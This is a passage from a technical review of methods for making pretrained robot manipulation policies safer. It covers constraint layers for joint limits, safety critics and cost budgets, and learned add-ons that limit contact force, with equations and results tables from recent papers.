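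The best model scored 51.2 out of 100 on a measure that balances missed collisions against false alarms. A human expert scored 59.9 with the same kind of camera views and 75.3 with extra outside views. On average, the models recognised only 34% of imminent collisions with the surroundings, the kind that matters most for a robot arm on a cluttered table. In about half of their errors on these clips, the models wrongly attributed the danger to the person.

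ShieldVLA can tolerate a scorer that predicts violations poorly. Even if the margin turns negative only at contact, repeated backups carry the low value to earlier states. Tetteh and Fleming's method can't do this with its image scores. It averages them over a whole batch of episodes before they reach the multiplier, which would erase the timing of even a perfect warning.

A test in ShieldVLA supports this explanation. It replaced the image ratings with a collision signal, which set the margin to +1 when the robot was safe and −5 on collision. On Franka-Reach, cost fell further, from 3.5 to 1.2, but safe success dropped from 45% to 25%. On the fetching task, the collision signal raised success from 49% to 60% but also raised cost. A collision signal is therefore worth trying before a vision-language model where a simulator or contact sensor can report collisions.

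### A gate for diffusion policies

ShieldVLA's gate and recovery gradient both depend on the policy's mean action, which may not be meaningful for a diffusion policy. If the policy sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the average of the two paths can go through the obstacle. The critic would flag this average path even though the policy never takes it, and training would then change motions that were already safe. Checking sampled actions would fix the gate, but the recovery gradient would still have to pass through the denoising steps or be turned into a training target for them.

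Safe Score Matching takes the second approach. Li and colleagues train one critic for reward and another for safety, and use their gradients as targets for the denoising network. Where the safety critic predicts that a safe continuation exists, the target steers actions towards higher reward, provided the action itself is safe. Elsewhere, it steers them towards a smaller worst-case violation. As in PACT, a gradient becomes a noise target, so training doesn't require computing likelihoods. In one simulated example, a quadrotor starting from nearly identical positions can pass obstacles on either side. A policy built around one mean action would struggle to learn this.

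On two locomotion tasks with speed limits and a cost budget of 25, the method had average costs of 0.5 and 0.0. ALGD, the diffusion method with an augmented Lagrangian, had average costs of 6.5 and 42.0 and earned similar rewards. But Li and colleagues train every policy from scratch and do not test manipulation or real robots.

Li and colleagues' method also extends Q-score matching, which collapsed in the PACT experiments when trained with only a safety gradient. Adding a task reward should help, but the training target still includes nothing from a base policy, so the policy would keep a pretrained skill only where the reward critic has learned that skill's value. Adding the base policy's noise prediction to the target, as PACT does, might protect the skill, but they do not test this.

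### RADPO: pricing the first violation

Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (RADPO), avoid critic gradients altogether. Their safety network predicts how likely and how near the next violation is:

H(s) = E[γ_c^τ],

where τ is the number of steps until the first violation and a rollout without one counts as zero. With their setting of γ_c = 0.9, a certain violation in five steps has a value of 0.59, and one in 20 steps has a value of 0.12. A one-in-five chance of a violation in five steps also gives 0.12, so H is not a plain probability. It also predicts what the policy will do, not whether a safe alternative exists, which makes it a weaker notion than the reachability used in ShieldVLA.

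RADPO subtracts this prediction from the task reward:

r̃ = r − βλH(s′),

where s′ is the next state and β is fixed. The multiplier λ adjusts to a cost budget, as in SafeVLA. This feedback is necessary because H ignores how severe a violation is and how many more follow.

The policy then improves by reweighting its own actions:

1. For a recorded state, the policy generates 32 candidate actions, and the algorithm adds a little noise to each.
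2. Two critics trained on r̃ score the candidates, and the algorithm uses the lower score for each.
3. It standardises the scores and gives each candidate a weight proportional to the exponential of the result.
4. The denoising network trains on all the candidates, with each one's loss multiplied by its weight.

If there were two candidates, scored one standard deviation above and below their mean, their weights would be 1.76 and 0.24, so the network would learn about seven times as strongly from the better one. Training doesn't require the likelihood of an action or a gradient through the denoising steps. The scoring also works when the good candidates form two separate groups, because it never averages actions.

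Simsir and colleagues tested RADPO on ten tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a simulated benchmark, with a cost limit of 25 and six seeds per task. In four tasks, a simple robot must steer around hazards or along a bounded circle. In the other six, a robot must run or swim without exceeding a speed limit. On both circle tasks, RADPO had higher reward and lower cost than every other safe method tested, including ALGD. It had the highest reward on the two hazard tasks. No other method beat it on both measures on four of the locomotion tasks, but other methods did better on Ant and Hopper.

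The results depended heavily on where the safety penalty was applied. In one variant, Simsir and colleagues left the reward unchanged and subtracted a cost term when computing the action weights. On CarGoal1, a hazard task, reward dropped sharply before partly recovering, and on PointCircle1 it fell and did not recover. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the variant remained stable and earned more reward than RADPO, with a safety cost near the budget.

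This variant also replaced H with an ordinary prediction of future cost. But a version that used the same prediction to shape the reward did not collapse, so the placement of the penalty more likely caused the collapse. It could do so in two ways. First, the algorithm clips the standardised reward and cost terms to between −3 and 3, then multiplies the cost term by λ, which can reach 10, so a cost term of up to 30 can outweigh a reward term of at most 3. Second, any swing in λ changes the weights at once, whereas with a shaped reward the critics have to learn the change first, which smooths it.

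RADPO's update would suit post-training a diffusion policy, because it already learns from weighted samples of the policy's own actions. It could also work with a flow-matching loss. But the experiments do not show that it would preserve a manipulation skill. RADPO starts with an untrained policy and needs one to three million environment steps, and the policy violates constraints as it learns. Nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to a base policy. RADPO also needs a task reward and careful tuning, since the step size for λ varied sixtyfold between tasks.

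The safety estimate H learns from stored rollouts, many produced by older versions of the policy, so it can misjudge what the current policy will do. Simsir and colleagues accept this so that they can reuse scarce examples of violations, and they state that H is a training signal, not a safety certificate. The budget is also loose for physical limits. A cost of 25 in these tasks allows a violation in 25 of 1,000 steps, but a single step above a force limit can break a glass.

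## Building hard limits into action generation: ActSafeGuard

The training methods covered so far make violations rarer but cannot rule one out at any given step. However, a policy can check some limits, such as joint-angle ranges, before the robot moves, because they depend only on the command. In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained flow policies with a layer that enforces such limits at every step of action generation.

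Most methods for hard limits do not change training. *ConicFlow* (2026) notes that they usually *project* samples during generation, moving each one to the nearest point within the limits. Ma and colleagues object that such a policy learns to generate actions without the limits and then has to act under them. Their layer is active during both training and use.

### Stopping at the nearest boundary

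A flow policy turns noise into an action chunk in a fixed number of steps N, which is 10 for π0.5 in these experiments. Let x be the unfinished chunk and d the change that the network proposes for the next step. The limits are linear inequalities,

n_i · x ≤ b_i for every i,

and the chunks that satisfy all of them form the *feasible set*. The upper limit of a joint is one such inequality. A speed limit bounds the difference between neighbouring commands, and also the difference between the first command and the arm's current position, so the feasible set changes as the arm moves.

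The room left before limit i is b_i − n_i · x, and the proposed step would use up n_i · d of it. The layer computes

α = the smallest value of (b_i − n_i · x)/(n_i · d) among the limits with n_i · d > 0,

and then applies the step s d, with s = min(1, α). A step that stays within the limits goes through unchanged. Any other step stops exactly at the nearest boundary. If a joint's value is 1.0 rad, its limit is 1.2 and the network proposes a step of 0.4, the room left is 0.2. The layer therefore scales the step by 0.5, and the value ends at 1.2.

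These are sampling steps, and the robot executes only commands from the finished chunk. Keeping every intermediate version feasible ensures that the finished one is feasible too.

*PolyFlow* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had already used the distance to the boundary in this way, but its network also learned what fraction of that distance to cover. ActSafeGuard adds nothing for the network to learn and leaves feasible steps unchanged. This suits post-training better because it preserves more of the base policy's behavior.

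### Learning to turn instead of being cut off

Training uses demonstrations and an imitation loss, the average of

‖s d − Δ*‖²,

where Δ* is one N-th of the straight line from the starting noise to the demonstrated chunk. The loss applies to the shortened step, so its gradient has to pass back through the scaling factor s.

Suppose a step runs into the boundary n · x = b. A small change δd in the proposal then changes the applied step by

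α (I − d n^T/(n · d)) δd.

Multiplying this by n^T gives zero, so no small change in the proposal can move the sample across the boundary. Setting δd proportional to d also gives zero, so a longer step in the same direction changes nothing. The remaining changes only slide the end point along the boundary.

With a second joint added to the example, a proposal of (0.4, 0.2) becomes (0.2, 0.1), because under position limits the layer scales all the joints in a command by the same factor. Doubling the proposal to (0.8, 0.4) still gives (0.2, 0.1), but changing it to (0.4, 0.3) gives (0.2, 0.15), so the second joint moves further while the first still stops at its limit. If the demonstration has more movement in the second joint, the network learns to change the step's direction to match.

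The same property can make the training gradient zero even when the action is wrong. If the target is (0.1, 0.1), the first joint moves twice as far as it should, but no small change in the proposal would shorten its movement, so the gradient is zero. Training examples whose steps stay within the limits can still correct the error. But a policy may also learn to rely on the layer, and Ma and colleagues do not report how their fine-tuned policies behave without it.

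To test whether the gradient matters, they trained a version that treats s as a constant during the backward pass. In the example, this version's gradient implies that lowering the first joint's proposal from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces its movement to 0.15, but the joint still moves 0.2. With position and speed limits, success at placing a shoe fell from 98% to 3%. With position limits alone, success at placing a cup fell only from 97% to 95%, which is within the noise. Leaving the limits out of training and clipping the finished chunk gave 90% on the shoe task, so a constraint layer with the wrong gradient can be worse than having no layer during training.

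### Conditions of the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if generation starts from a feasible sample, and Gaussian noise is often infeasible. Speed limits make a feasible random start even less likely. If a joint has a range of 2 rad and may move 0.1 rad per command, two random positions are close enough only about one time in ten, and a sequence of 50 almost never stays within the limit throughout. The starting chunk therefore has to be smooth, for example a single arm position repeated throughout. If something has pushed the arm well outside its range, there may be no feasible chunk.

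The feasible set must also be *convex*, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear inequalities always describe a convex set. Training relies on convexity because its targets lie on straight lines between noise and demonstrations. Squared error also makes the network learn the average of many targets, and Ma and colleagues prove in *PolyFlow* that the average of feasible updates is feasible when the set is convex. Convexity also helps during execution, because when the controller interpolates between two commands within the joint ranges, every intermediate command is within them too.

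Finally, the bounds have to be correct, and they apply to commands rather than to the arm's actual motion, so an arm that overshoots its commanded angle can still leave its range. In *PolyFlow*'s walking simulations, where the limits applied to predicted states, small violations occurred during execution.

### Results on four two-armed tasks

Ma and colleagues tested ActSafeGuard in RoboTwin, the simulator used for PACT, on lifting a pot, placing a shoe, hanging a mug and placing an empty cup. The limits covered the 12 arm joints but not the grippers. The base policies were π0.5 and Fast-WAM, which also learns to predict video during training but generates actions directly when it runs.

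Ma and colleagues compared the layer with three other ways of enforcing the limits. Projection corrects the sample at every generation step, and truncation clips the finished chunk, both without changing training. The third method, GaugeFlow, does change training. It comes from *Gauge Flow Matching* (Li, Liang and Chen, 2026) and maps the feasible set onto a ball, generates samples there and maps them back. Ma and colleagues could not use it with speed limits because it needs a feasible set that stays fixed.

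The table gives mean success rates over the four tasks, with 100 rollouts per task.

| Method | π0.5, position | π0.5, position and speed | Fast-WAM, position | Fast-WAM, position and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits enforced | 75.25% | 75.25% | 83.25% | 83.25% |
| Projection | 74.75% | 76.25% | 76.25% | 75.50% |
| Truncation | 77.25% | 76.75% | 79.50% | 81.75% |
| GaugeFlow | 75.00% | – | 77.25% | – |
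| ActSafeGuard | 80.25% | 81.50% | 82.00% | 83.00% |

(The paper's appendix lists the Fast-WAM results for the two kinds of limits the other way round, which makes little difference here.)

All four enforcement methods kept every executed step within the limits, so they differ only in how well they preserve task success. ActSafeGuard had the highest mean success rate in every column. The difference between two of these means has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so π0.5's gains of 5 and 6.25 points over the policy without limits are probably real, while Fast-WAM's small losses could be due to chance. ActSafeGuard's lead over truncation ranges from 1.25 to 4.75 points, and only the largest lead is clearly beyond the noise. Simple clipping is therefore a strong alternative for joint limits, particularly because it needs no retraining.

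The policies without limits were fine-tuned in the same way as ActSafeGuard, with the same pretrained weights, 300 demonstrations per task and training settings, so extra training cannot explain the gain. The limits likely improved π0.5's success partly because Ma and colleagues derived them from the demonstrations, so a command outside the limits is probably a mistake. Most of the gain with position limits came from hanging the mug, where success rose from 21% to 34%.

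In the comparison with projection, the policy was not trained with projection in place, so ActSafeGuard's advantage could come from scaling steps or simply from training with the limits in place. *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* (Christopher, Warner and Fioretto, 2026) trains a flow model through a projection. With the same sampler, this reduced the error of the average prediction on three of four simulated physics problems. The method also works as a fine-tuning step, although solving the projection for every training example adds computation. The paper does not test it on robots, so it remains unclear which explanation is right.

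### What the limits cover

For each joint, Ma and colleagues set the position limits at the lowest and highest values in the demonstrations, and the speed limit at the largest change between consecutive commands. They then tightened any position limit that exceeded the robot's specifications. Every demonstration therefore stayed within the limits, but imitation alone did not keep the policies within them. With position limits, only 51% of π0.5's steps and 23% of Fast-WAM's were within bounds.

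These figures do not mean that most steps were dangerous. Many of the bounds are exactly zero, probably because an idle arm rests at that position, so even a tiny error would count as a violation. Other bounds are too loose to protect anything. In the shoe task, one joint has a speed limit of 3.98 rad per command, more than half a turn, while most of the others are below 0.2 rad. The layer would allow a violent motion even while enforcing this limit perfectly. The limit may come from a single faulty jump in the recordings.

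The experiments also never required a policy to be safer than its demonstrations. If an engineer halved the speed limit, many demonstrated motions would exceed it, and the network would train on targets it could not reach, which might substantially lower its success rate. New demonstrations within the tighter limit would avoid this problem but add to the data the method already needs.

Nor do joint limits prevent collisions or excessive force, since an arm can hit the table with every joint in range.

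A small test on a real two-armed robot used a constraint closer to a spatial limit. The layer kept the gripper inside an L-shaped corridor while the robot guided a ball along a track with a magnetic wand. After fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in all five attempts with the layer and in four of five without it. On a second task, picking up a cube, both versions succeeded in all five attempts. An L-shape is not convex, but the layer can still stop each step at the point where it would leave the corridor. The straight lines used as training targets can cut across the corner, so part of the method's justification does not hold there.

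### Learning from a yes-or-no check

Obstacles are harder to handle because the feasible set is usually neither convex nor available as a formula. A collision checker can still test whether any single arm position is safe. *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends the constraint layer to use only these yes-or-no results.

To shorten a step, the layer checks evenly spaced points along it. If one is unsafe, the layer repeatedly halves the interval between that point and the last safe one, then ends the step at the last position that passed the check.

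Computing the gradient also requires the boundary's outward direction n, which a yes-or-no check does not provide. During training, the method therefore estimates n by checking pairs of points on opposite sides of a point near the boundary. If the point in direction u is unsafe and the opposite point is safe, the method adds u to a running sum. It skips pairs where both points are safe or both are unsafe. The final sum, scaled to length one, replaces n in the earlier formula.

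Ma and colleagues tested this on one RoboTwin task, in which an arm moves a bottle from left to right without hitting another bottle or the table. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 150 demonstrations from a motion planner that kept extra clearance around obstacles. The checker used exact object positions from the simulator and included the gripped bottle in its checks.

| Policy | Success | Safe steps | Time per chunk |
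|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ordinary noise | 13/30 | 78.25% | 0.071 s |
| π0.5, start near current arm position | 0/30 | 94.12% | 0.076 s |
| With layer, no boundary gradient | 8/30 | 100% | 1.808 s |
| With layer and boundary gradient | 11/30 | 100% | 1.345 s |

The layer removed all violations that the checker could detect, and the success rate stayed close to that of ordinary π0.5. With 30 attempts, neither the difference of two successes between them nor the lead of three over the version without the boundary gradient means much. The two best policies both failed more often than they succeeded. Ma and colleagues do not report how many of ordinary π0.5's 13 successes were free of violations, so it is also unclear whether the safe success rate improved.

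The second row shows how much the choice of starting sample can matter. The layer needs a feasible starting sample, so generation begins with a safe arm position close to the current one. Without the layer, π0.5 never completed the task from such a sample, even though it had been fine-tuned on the same demonstrations.

Checking collisions made generation about 19 times slower. The checker also has to run whenever the robot does, so a deployed robot would need the obstacles' locations. PACT avoids this requirement. Enforcing joint limits requires only the arm's joint readings.

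The layer would have two problems even with a perfect checker. It can shorten a step but not redirect it, so a policy that heads for the wrong side of an obstacle may just stop. Fine-tuning is supposed to teach the policy the right route, but a straight training path can pass through the obstacle even when both ends are safe. The layer also checks only the arm positions in the chunk, not the movement between them.

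## Limiting contact force with a trained add-on to a frozen policy

A constraint layer works for joint limits, but contact force also depends on what the arm touches and arises only once contact begins. Several recent methods therefore keep the pretrained policy frozen and train a small module that uses force measurements to adjust the motion during contact. These methods were designed mainly to raise task success, and few set a limit on force.

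### How a position error becomes a force

Arms that work in contact often use a controller that makes the gripper behave like a mass on a damped spring. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Compliant Policy*, write it as

M ẍ + D ẋ + K(x − x_ref) = F_ext,

where x is the gripper's actual position, x_ref is the commanded position and F_ext is the force from outside. M, D and K set the apparent mass, damping and stiffness. When the gripper rests against a rigid surface, the first two terms vanish and the size of the force is

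F = k × penetration,

where the penetration is how far the commanded position lies beyond the surface. At a stiffness of 20,000 N/m, a command that is 1 mm too deep produces 20 N. At 500 N/m, the same command produces 0.5 N. If the object gives way too, the two stiffnesses combine like springs in series, and the softer one dominates.

A robot arm can fail at a task if it is too soft. In one task that Jiang and colleagues study, a robot flips a cube with a single finger. The finger needs high stiffness to reach the cube's edge precisely and lower stiffness once it touches the cube, but if the stiffness is too low, it cannot push hard enough to finish the flip. Ordinary demonstrations record the arm's motion but not how stiff it should have been at each moment, so a policy cannot learn the right stiffness from them.

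Force is also hard to limit because it can rise faster than the policy can respond. If the commanded position advances into a rigid surface at 0.1 m/s with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m, the force rises by 2 N every millisecond and reaches 200 N in a tenth of a second. An impact can peak even sooner, about (π/2)√(μ/k) after first contact, which is 5 milliseconds in the earlier example of a robot striking a person with 280 N. A camera that takes 30 images a second delivers one only every 33 milliseconds, and a policy executing a 0.8-second chunk will not use a new image until the chunk ends. The image may not help even then, because a gripper pressing on a rigid table with 0.5 N looks the same as one pressing with 20 N.

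The experiments covered so far provide little evidence about such peaks. The size of the peaks in Fan and colleagues' simulations depends partly on the physics engine, and Wu and colleagues did not measure force in their tests of PACT.

Harmful forces can also build up without an impact. A door handle moves along a fixed arc, so a gripper on a slightly different path pulls against the hinge. In *Ensuring Force Safety in Vision-Guided Robotic Manipulation via Implicit Tactile Calibration*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model that uses live force readings to correct its planned motion. They report much smaller harmful forces in simulated and real door opening. However, they built a new model for this one task, while the methods below add force feedback to an existing policy.

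### ForceRFT: learning corrections of a millimetre

A *residual policy* adds a learned correction to each command of a frozen base policy. In *ForceRFT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train one on a real Franka arm with a wrist force sensor. Their base policy is SmolVLA, a flow-based VLA that they first fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task with the wrist force as an extra input. SmolVLA receives a force reading only when it generates a chunk of commands, so the reading is out of date by the time the robot executes the later ones.

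The residual policy runs ten times a second and uses no images. Its input is 25 numbers: the robot's state, the forces and moments at the wrist, their recent change, and the base policy's proposed motion. Its output shifts the target by at most 1 mm along each axis and 0.5° about each axis. The output starts at zero, so the robot initially behaves exactly like the base policy.

The residual policy then learns from 30 minutes of practice per task. An operator watches and takes over when the robot needs help. A completed task earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. Two critic networks learn to predict this reward from the robot's own actions, and the residual policy minimises

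−0.1 Q + (imitation error) + 0.1 (size of the correction),

where Q is the lower of the two critics' predictions and the imitation error is the distance from the operator's corrections. The critics don't learn from the stretches under human control, and credit never passes back across a takeover. If the operator frees a jammed plug and the insertion then succeeds, the actions that jammed it earn nothing.

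The table gives successes out of 30 attempts. The third method trains the same residual policy on the operator's corrections alone, without the reward.

| Method | Plug insertion | Ring on peg | Whiteboard wiping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA without force | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| SmolVLA with force input | 12 | 17 | 4 |
| Residual, imitation only | 19 | 22 | 8 |
| ForceRFT | 25 | 27 | 11 |

Across all three tasks, the frozen force-aware policy succeeded in 33 of 90 attempts and ForceRFT in 63, a difference far too large to be chance. ForceRFT's lead over imitation alone (63 against 49) is less certain but probably real. Fresh force readings also matter. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed the wrist measurements from the residual policy and its critics, successful plug insertions fell from 25 to 19, although the base policy still received force readings.

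ForceRFT uses force only to choose the action. The reward has no force term, so an insertion at 50 N earns as much as one at 5 N, and the researchers report no measured forces. The 1 mm cap is not a force limit either, because at 20,000 N/m, a 1 mm correction can add 20 N along one axis to whatever force the base policy's command already causes. A protective stop by the robot counted as a failure, and none of ForceRFT's eight failures on the plug and ring tasks was of this kind. This indirect evidence is mildly reassuring, but it rules out only extreme forces.

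### UniReflex: predicting how hard to press

*UniReflex* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes force part of the output by attaching a small recurrent network to a frozen policy (Diffusion Policy, π0 or DreamZero). DreamZero has about 23 billion parameters and builds on predictions of how the scene will change. The recurrent network reads live feedback from the robot, the current position within the action chunk, and the frozen policy's internal representation of the coming motion, taken just before the last layer turns it into an action. At each control cycle (the paper gives no rate in hertz), the network outputs a gripper pose, a target force and a stiffness for each direction.

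The training signal is imitation of 200 remote-controlled demonstrations per task. When an operator presses on something, the operator's own control arm moves a little further than the robot's arm, which the object has stopped. Huang and colleagues use this gap Δx to recover the intended force:

F_intent ≈ K_virtual Δx,

where K_virtual is the effective stiffness of the robot's position control. With 5,000 N/m and a gap of 2 mm, the intended force is 10 N. The direction of the gap also sets the stiffness label. If the operator pushes straight down, the network learns to be stiff vertically and soft sideways. This steadies the contact, but it also makes the arm stiffest in the direction in which it pushes, where an unexpected obstacle would then meet the most force.

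The robot follows the frozen policy's poses until it detects contact. A gate then switches control to the add-on, which regulates force and stiffness and makes small pose corrections. The table shows results with Diffusion Policy. The force error is the total difference between measured and target force during contact, divided by the total target force.

| Control during contact | Peeling a note: success / force error | Wiping a curved board | Wiping a slope |
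|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy alone | 30% / – | 30% / – | 30% / – |
| UniReflex | 90% / 5.8% | 70% / 8.9% | 70% / 6.8% |
| UniReflex without learned stiffness | 50% / 32.4% | 30% / 38.7% | 40% / 35.6% |
| Hand-designed stiffness | 60% / 18.4% | 50% / 19.2% | 40% / 17.6% |

Across the three base policies, success in the contact phase rose by 20 to 60 percentage points on every task with sustained contact. Only plugging in a charger, where contact is brief and the fit is tight, showed no clear improvement. The success rates come in steps of 10 points, which suggests about ten trials per rate, so individual comparisons are imprecise even though the pattern is consistent.

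With a steady target of 10 N, a force error of 5.8% would average about 0.6 N. That is good control, but a low error means only that the applied force was close to the target. If the network set a target of 60 N for an object that breaks at 40 N, perfect tracking would break it. A short force peak can also have little effect on an error averaged over the whole contact phase. UniReflex does not cap the force, and its targets are only as gentle as the demonstrations.

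In the recovery tests, someone tilted the support or pressed on the board during the task. With the add-on, the robot recovered in 80–100% of trials, compared with 10–20% for Diffusion Policy alone, and took 0.87 to 1.28 seconds to restore the target force. This is fast enough to keep wiping, but the force from an impact would peak hundreds of times sooner. Huang and colleagues consider the method better suited to sustained contact than to brief, forceful insertion.

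### What it takes to obey a stated limit

If an engineer wants the robot to stay below 7 N today and below 9 N tomorrow, the policy must take the limit as an input and be trained to stay below it. *FORGE* (2024) introduced this idea for assembly, training policies with randomly varied force thresholds so that an operator could change the threshold later without retraining.

He and Deng (2026), in *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, tested whether a policy actually uses such an input. A simulated arm pushes a peg into a tilted hole. A small network, neither diffusion nor flow, adds corrections of up to half a millimetre to a fixed insertion motion and chooses the speed and the controller's gain, which sets how stiffly the arm follows its target. It makes a decision 60 times a second. In each training episode, the limit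 F_max on the force along the hole is a random value between 6.5 and 9 N, and one of the penalties is the average of

[max(0, (F − 0.9 F_max)/F_max)]².

For a limit of 7 N, this penalty starts at 6.3 N and grows to 0.01 at the limit and 0.09 at 8.4 N. It therefore encourages the policy to slow down before the force exceeds the limit, and does so much more strongly afterwards. The reward also includes a target speed that falls as the force approaches the limit and is higher for looser limits.

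He and Deng trained a second policy in the same way but without giving it the force limit as an input. Averaged over all the limits tested, the two policies performed similarly, inserting the peg without exceeding the limit in 85.8% and 82.4% of attempts. But at 6.5 N, the tightest limit in training, the policy given the limit did so in 36.9% of attempts and the other in 3.1%. Both still inserted the peg. The policy without the limit pushed in the same way whatever the limit was, so its results improved at looser limits only because the same force was then within the limit.

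A policy can therefore have a good average while ignoring its force limit. Another variant, which was given the permitted range of gains but not the force limit, had the highest average, 89.3%, because it was gentle everywhere. Anyone testing a force-limited policy has to vary the limit and check that the behaviour changes with it.

Even the policy that was given the force limit did not obey it reliably, since about 63% of its attempts at 6.5 N failed the test. At 5.5 N, below the training range, every attempt failed, although most still completed the insertion. Making the contact 25% stiffer reduced the pass rate across limits to 32.5%, as one might expect when force is stiffness times penetration. The controller enforces a hard limit on the gain by clipping it at every step, but it cannot clip the contact force in the same way, because the force also depends on friction and position errors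 that are unavailable to the controller in advance.

Another way to learn a limit is to change the target position. In *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a layer that sits between any source of commands and the joint controllers. If the commanded position would produce a force above a threshold, the training reward uses the nearest position that would not. With a surface stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a threshold of 2 N, the target can lie at most 2 mm inside the surface. A separate penalty discourages any remaining excess force.

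The layer runs at 50 Hz and infers contact from the last half-second of joint movements, without a force sensor. In a box-lifting test, Nguyen and colleagues commanded the robot's hands to positions 7.5 to 17.5 cm inside the box. In simulation, the force rose with the commanded depth under an ordinary controller but stayed at or below 2 N at every depth with the learned layer. The real robot also lifted the box each time, but without a sensor nobody could confirm that the force stayed within 2 N. The commands came from scripts or a separately trained insertion policy, so the layer's effect on a diffusion or flow policy is untested.

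Jiang and colleagues come closest to combining a force limit with the kind of policy this report covers. They freeze a flow policy that already receives force readings, then use reinforcement learning in simulation to train a residual policy that shifts the commanded position. Training includes a soft penalty for exceeding a force ceiling, along with a hard force stop. On a real arm, with objects in unfamiliar positions, the combined policy completed all 40 flipping and pushing trials, compared with 35 for the frozen policy alone. That difference is at the edge of what chance could explain, and the trials measured task success rather than force.

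A monitor that stops the robot is simpler, but it acts only after the force is already too high. In the simulated tests of *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026), a trial ends after three consecutive readings above 30 N. Waiting for three readings filters out sensor noise but would also miss a single sharp peak.

### What freezing protects

Training the add-on cannot make a frozen base policy forget what it has learned. If the add-on outputs zero, the robot behaves exactly as it would under the base policy alone, and a small cap on the correction keeps the robot near motions that already work. This avoids the collapse that Wu and colleagues saw when policies trained repeatedly on their own worsening rollouts. In *UniReflex*, adding the module changed success before contact by at most 10 percentage points.

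But if the add-on takes control of the arm, it can still make the robot fail at a skill that the frozen policy retains. When Huang and colleagues removed the gate and let the fast network control the whole task, success in the approach phase fell from 80–90% to 0–30%.

Freezing the policy also limits how much the robot can improve. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Never Too Late for Force*, tested this with LIFT, which adds force input to π0.5 during post-training and updates the whole network. They copy the part of π0.5 that generates actions and feed the copy recent force readings through a new connection whose output starts at zero, so the policy begins with its old behaviour. It then learns from human corrections on the real robot, mixed equally with earlier demonstrations that have no force readings. During a chunk, the robot reuses the results of the slow visual computation and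 refreshes its actions ten times a second as new force readings arrive.

The table compares the best scores during training. Towel folding and book insertion give partial credit for completed stages, and ring placement is scored pass or fail.

| Training of π0.5 | Towel folding | Book insertion | Ring on pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections, no force | 0.725 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Corrections, latest force reading only | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
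| LIFT | 0.825 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Giving the policy a history of recent force readings helped with the book and the ring but not with the towel. The policy that received only the latest reading sometimes kept pushing a book that had already reached the back of its slot. In the ring task, a sudden force spike could make this policy swing back and forth or move far from the pole. A force input can thus cause new unsafe motions if the policy responds to it incorrectly. LIFT has no force limit either, and its scores do not include force.

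Wang, Chen and colleagues also froze π0.5 and trained a residual policy with force input on the same kind of corrections. It did substantially worse than LIFT on all three tasks. They give two reasons. The base policy was weak and needed large corrections, and the residual had trouble learning when to intervene because its target was zero whenever the operator was not in control. The ForceRFT results fit the first explanation, since the gain was smallest in whiteboard wiping, where the base policy succeeded in only 4 of 30 attempts. A frozen policy with a small add-on is therefore a good choice when the robot nearly succeeds and fails by millimetres. If the robot often grasps the wrong thing or takes the wrong route, the base policy probably has to change.

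### Steering the noise instead of the action

A third option is to leave both the network and its output alone and change the random numbers from which it generates a motion. In *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (LP-DS), Simsir and Oguz replace the usual noise ε with

w = ε + Δ(s, ε),

where Δ is a small network that sees the situation s and the noise. It learns to maximise the expected task reward, subject to

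E[‖Δ‖²] ≤ δ.

An adjustable multiplier enforces this bound. The bound matters because the frozen policy learned to denoise ordinary Gaussian noise and can produce erratic actions from unusual inputs.

The bound also limits how much the robot's behaviour can change. When Δ varies little with ε, the KL divergence between the new and old noise is about half of E[‖Δ‖²], which is at most about 0.18 with δ = 0.35, the value used in most of their experiments. The same frozen network turns both kinds of noise into action chunks and cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence between the resulting action chunks is on average no larger. For comparison, dropping half of a policy's behaviour gives a divergence of 0.69.

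Simsir and Oguz trained Δ in simulation and tested it on a real Franka arm. Success at picking and placing a cube rose from 18 to 33 of 40 trials, and success at hanging a mug rose from 11 to 17 of 20. In a simulated walking task, changing the noise worked much better than adding a correction to the finished action. The bound needs some care because, in a toy task with four equally good goals, the policy kept visiting several of them under a tight bound but settled on one under a looser bound.

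LP-DS optimizes task reward, and its multiplier limits the distance from the base policy rather than force or collisions. One could subtract a force cost from the reward, much as Balaji and colleagues did with damage. But noise steering has a particular weakness in controlling force, because the robot chooses the noise before an action chunk begins and cannot use that choice to respond to a contact halfway through.

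### Sensors, practice and the risk of hard contact

ForceRFT, UniReflex and LIFT all need force sensing whenever the robot runs, whereas PACT needs its extra camera only in training. Nguyen and colleagues' method needs no force sensor, but it relies on joints that yield to contact and on a good model of the arm.

The methods differ more in how much human time they need. Besides its 50 demonstrations, ForceRFT needs half an hour of supervised practice per task. LIFT needs two to three hours and 20–30 episodes, with a skilled operator ready to take over throughout. UniReflex needs no practice by the robot, but its 200 demonstrations per task would take more than three hours at one minute each, and they require a control setup that records the positions of both arms. However, its training takes little compute. The network it adds to π0 has 6.6 million parameters, compared with 3.5 billion in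 the frozen policy.

Training on a real robot also exposes it to the forces it should learn to avoid. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) warns that exploration in assembly can easily produce destructive contact, and adds a fixed rule that lowers the permitted commanded force as soon as the robot detects resistance. In LIFT, the operator resets the robot when the force passes a hardware safety threshold. ForceRFT's small corrections reduce the added danger from exploration, but they can't stop the frozen policy itself from pressing hard.

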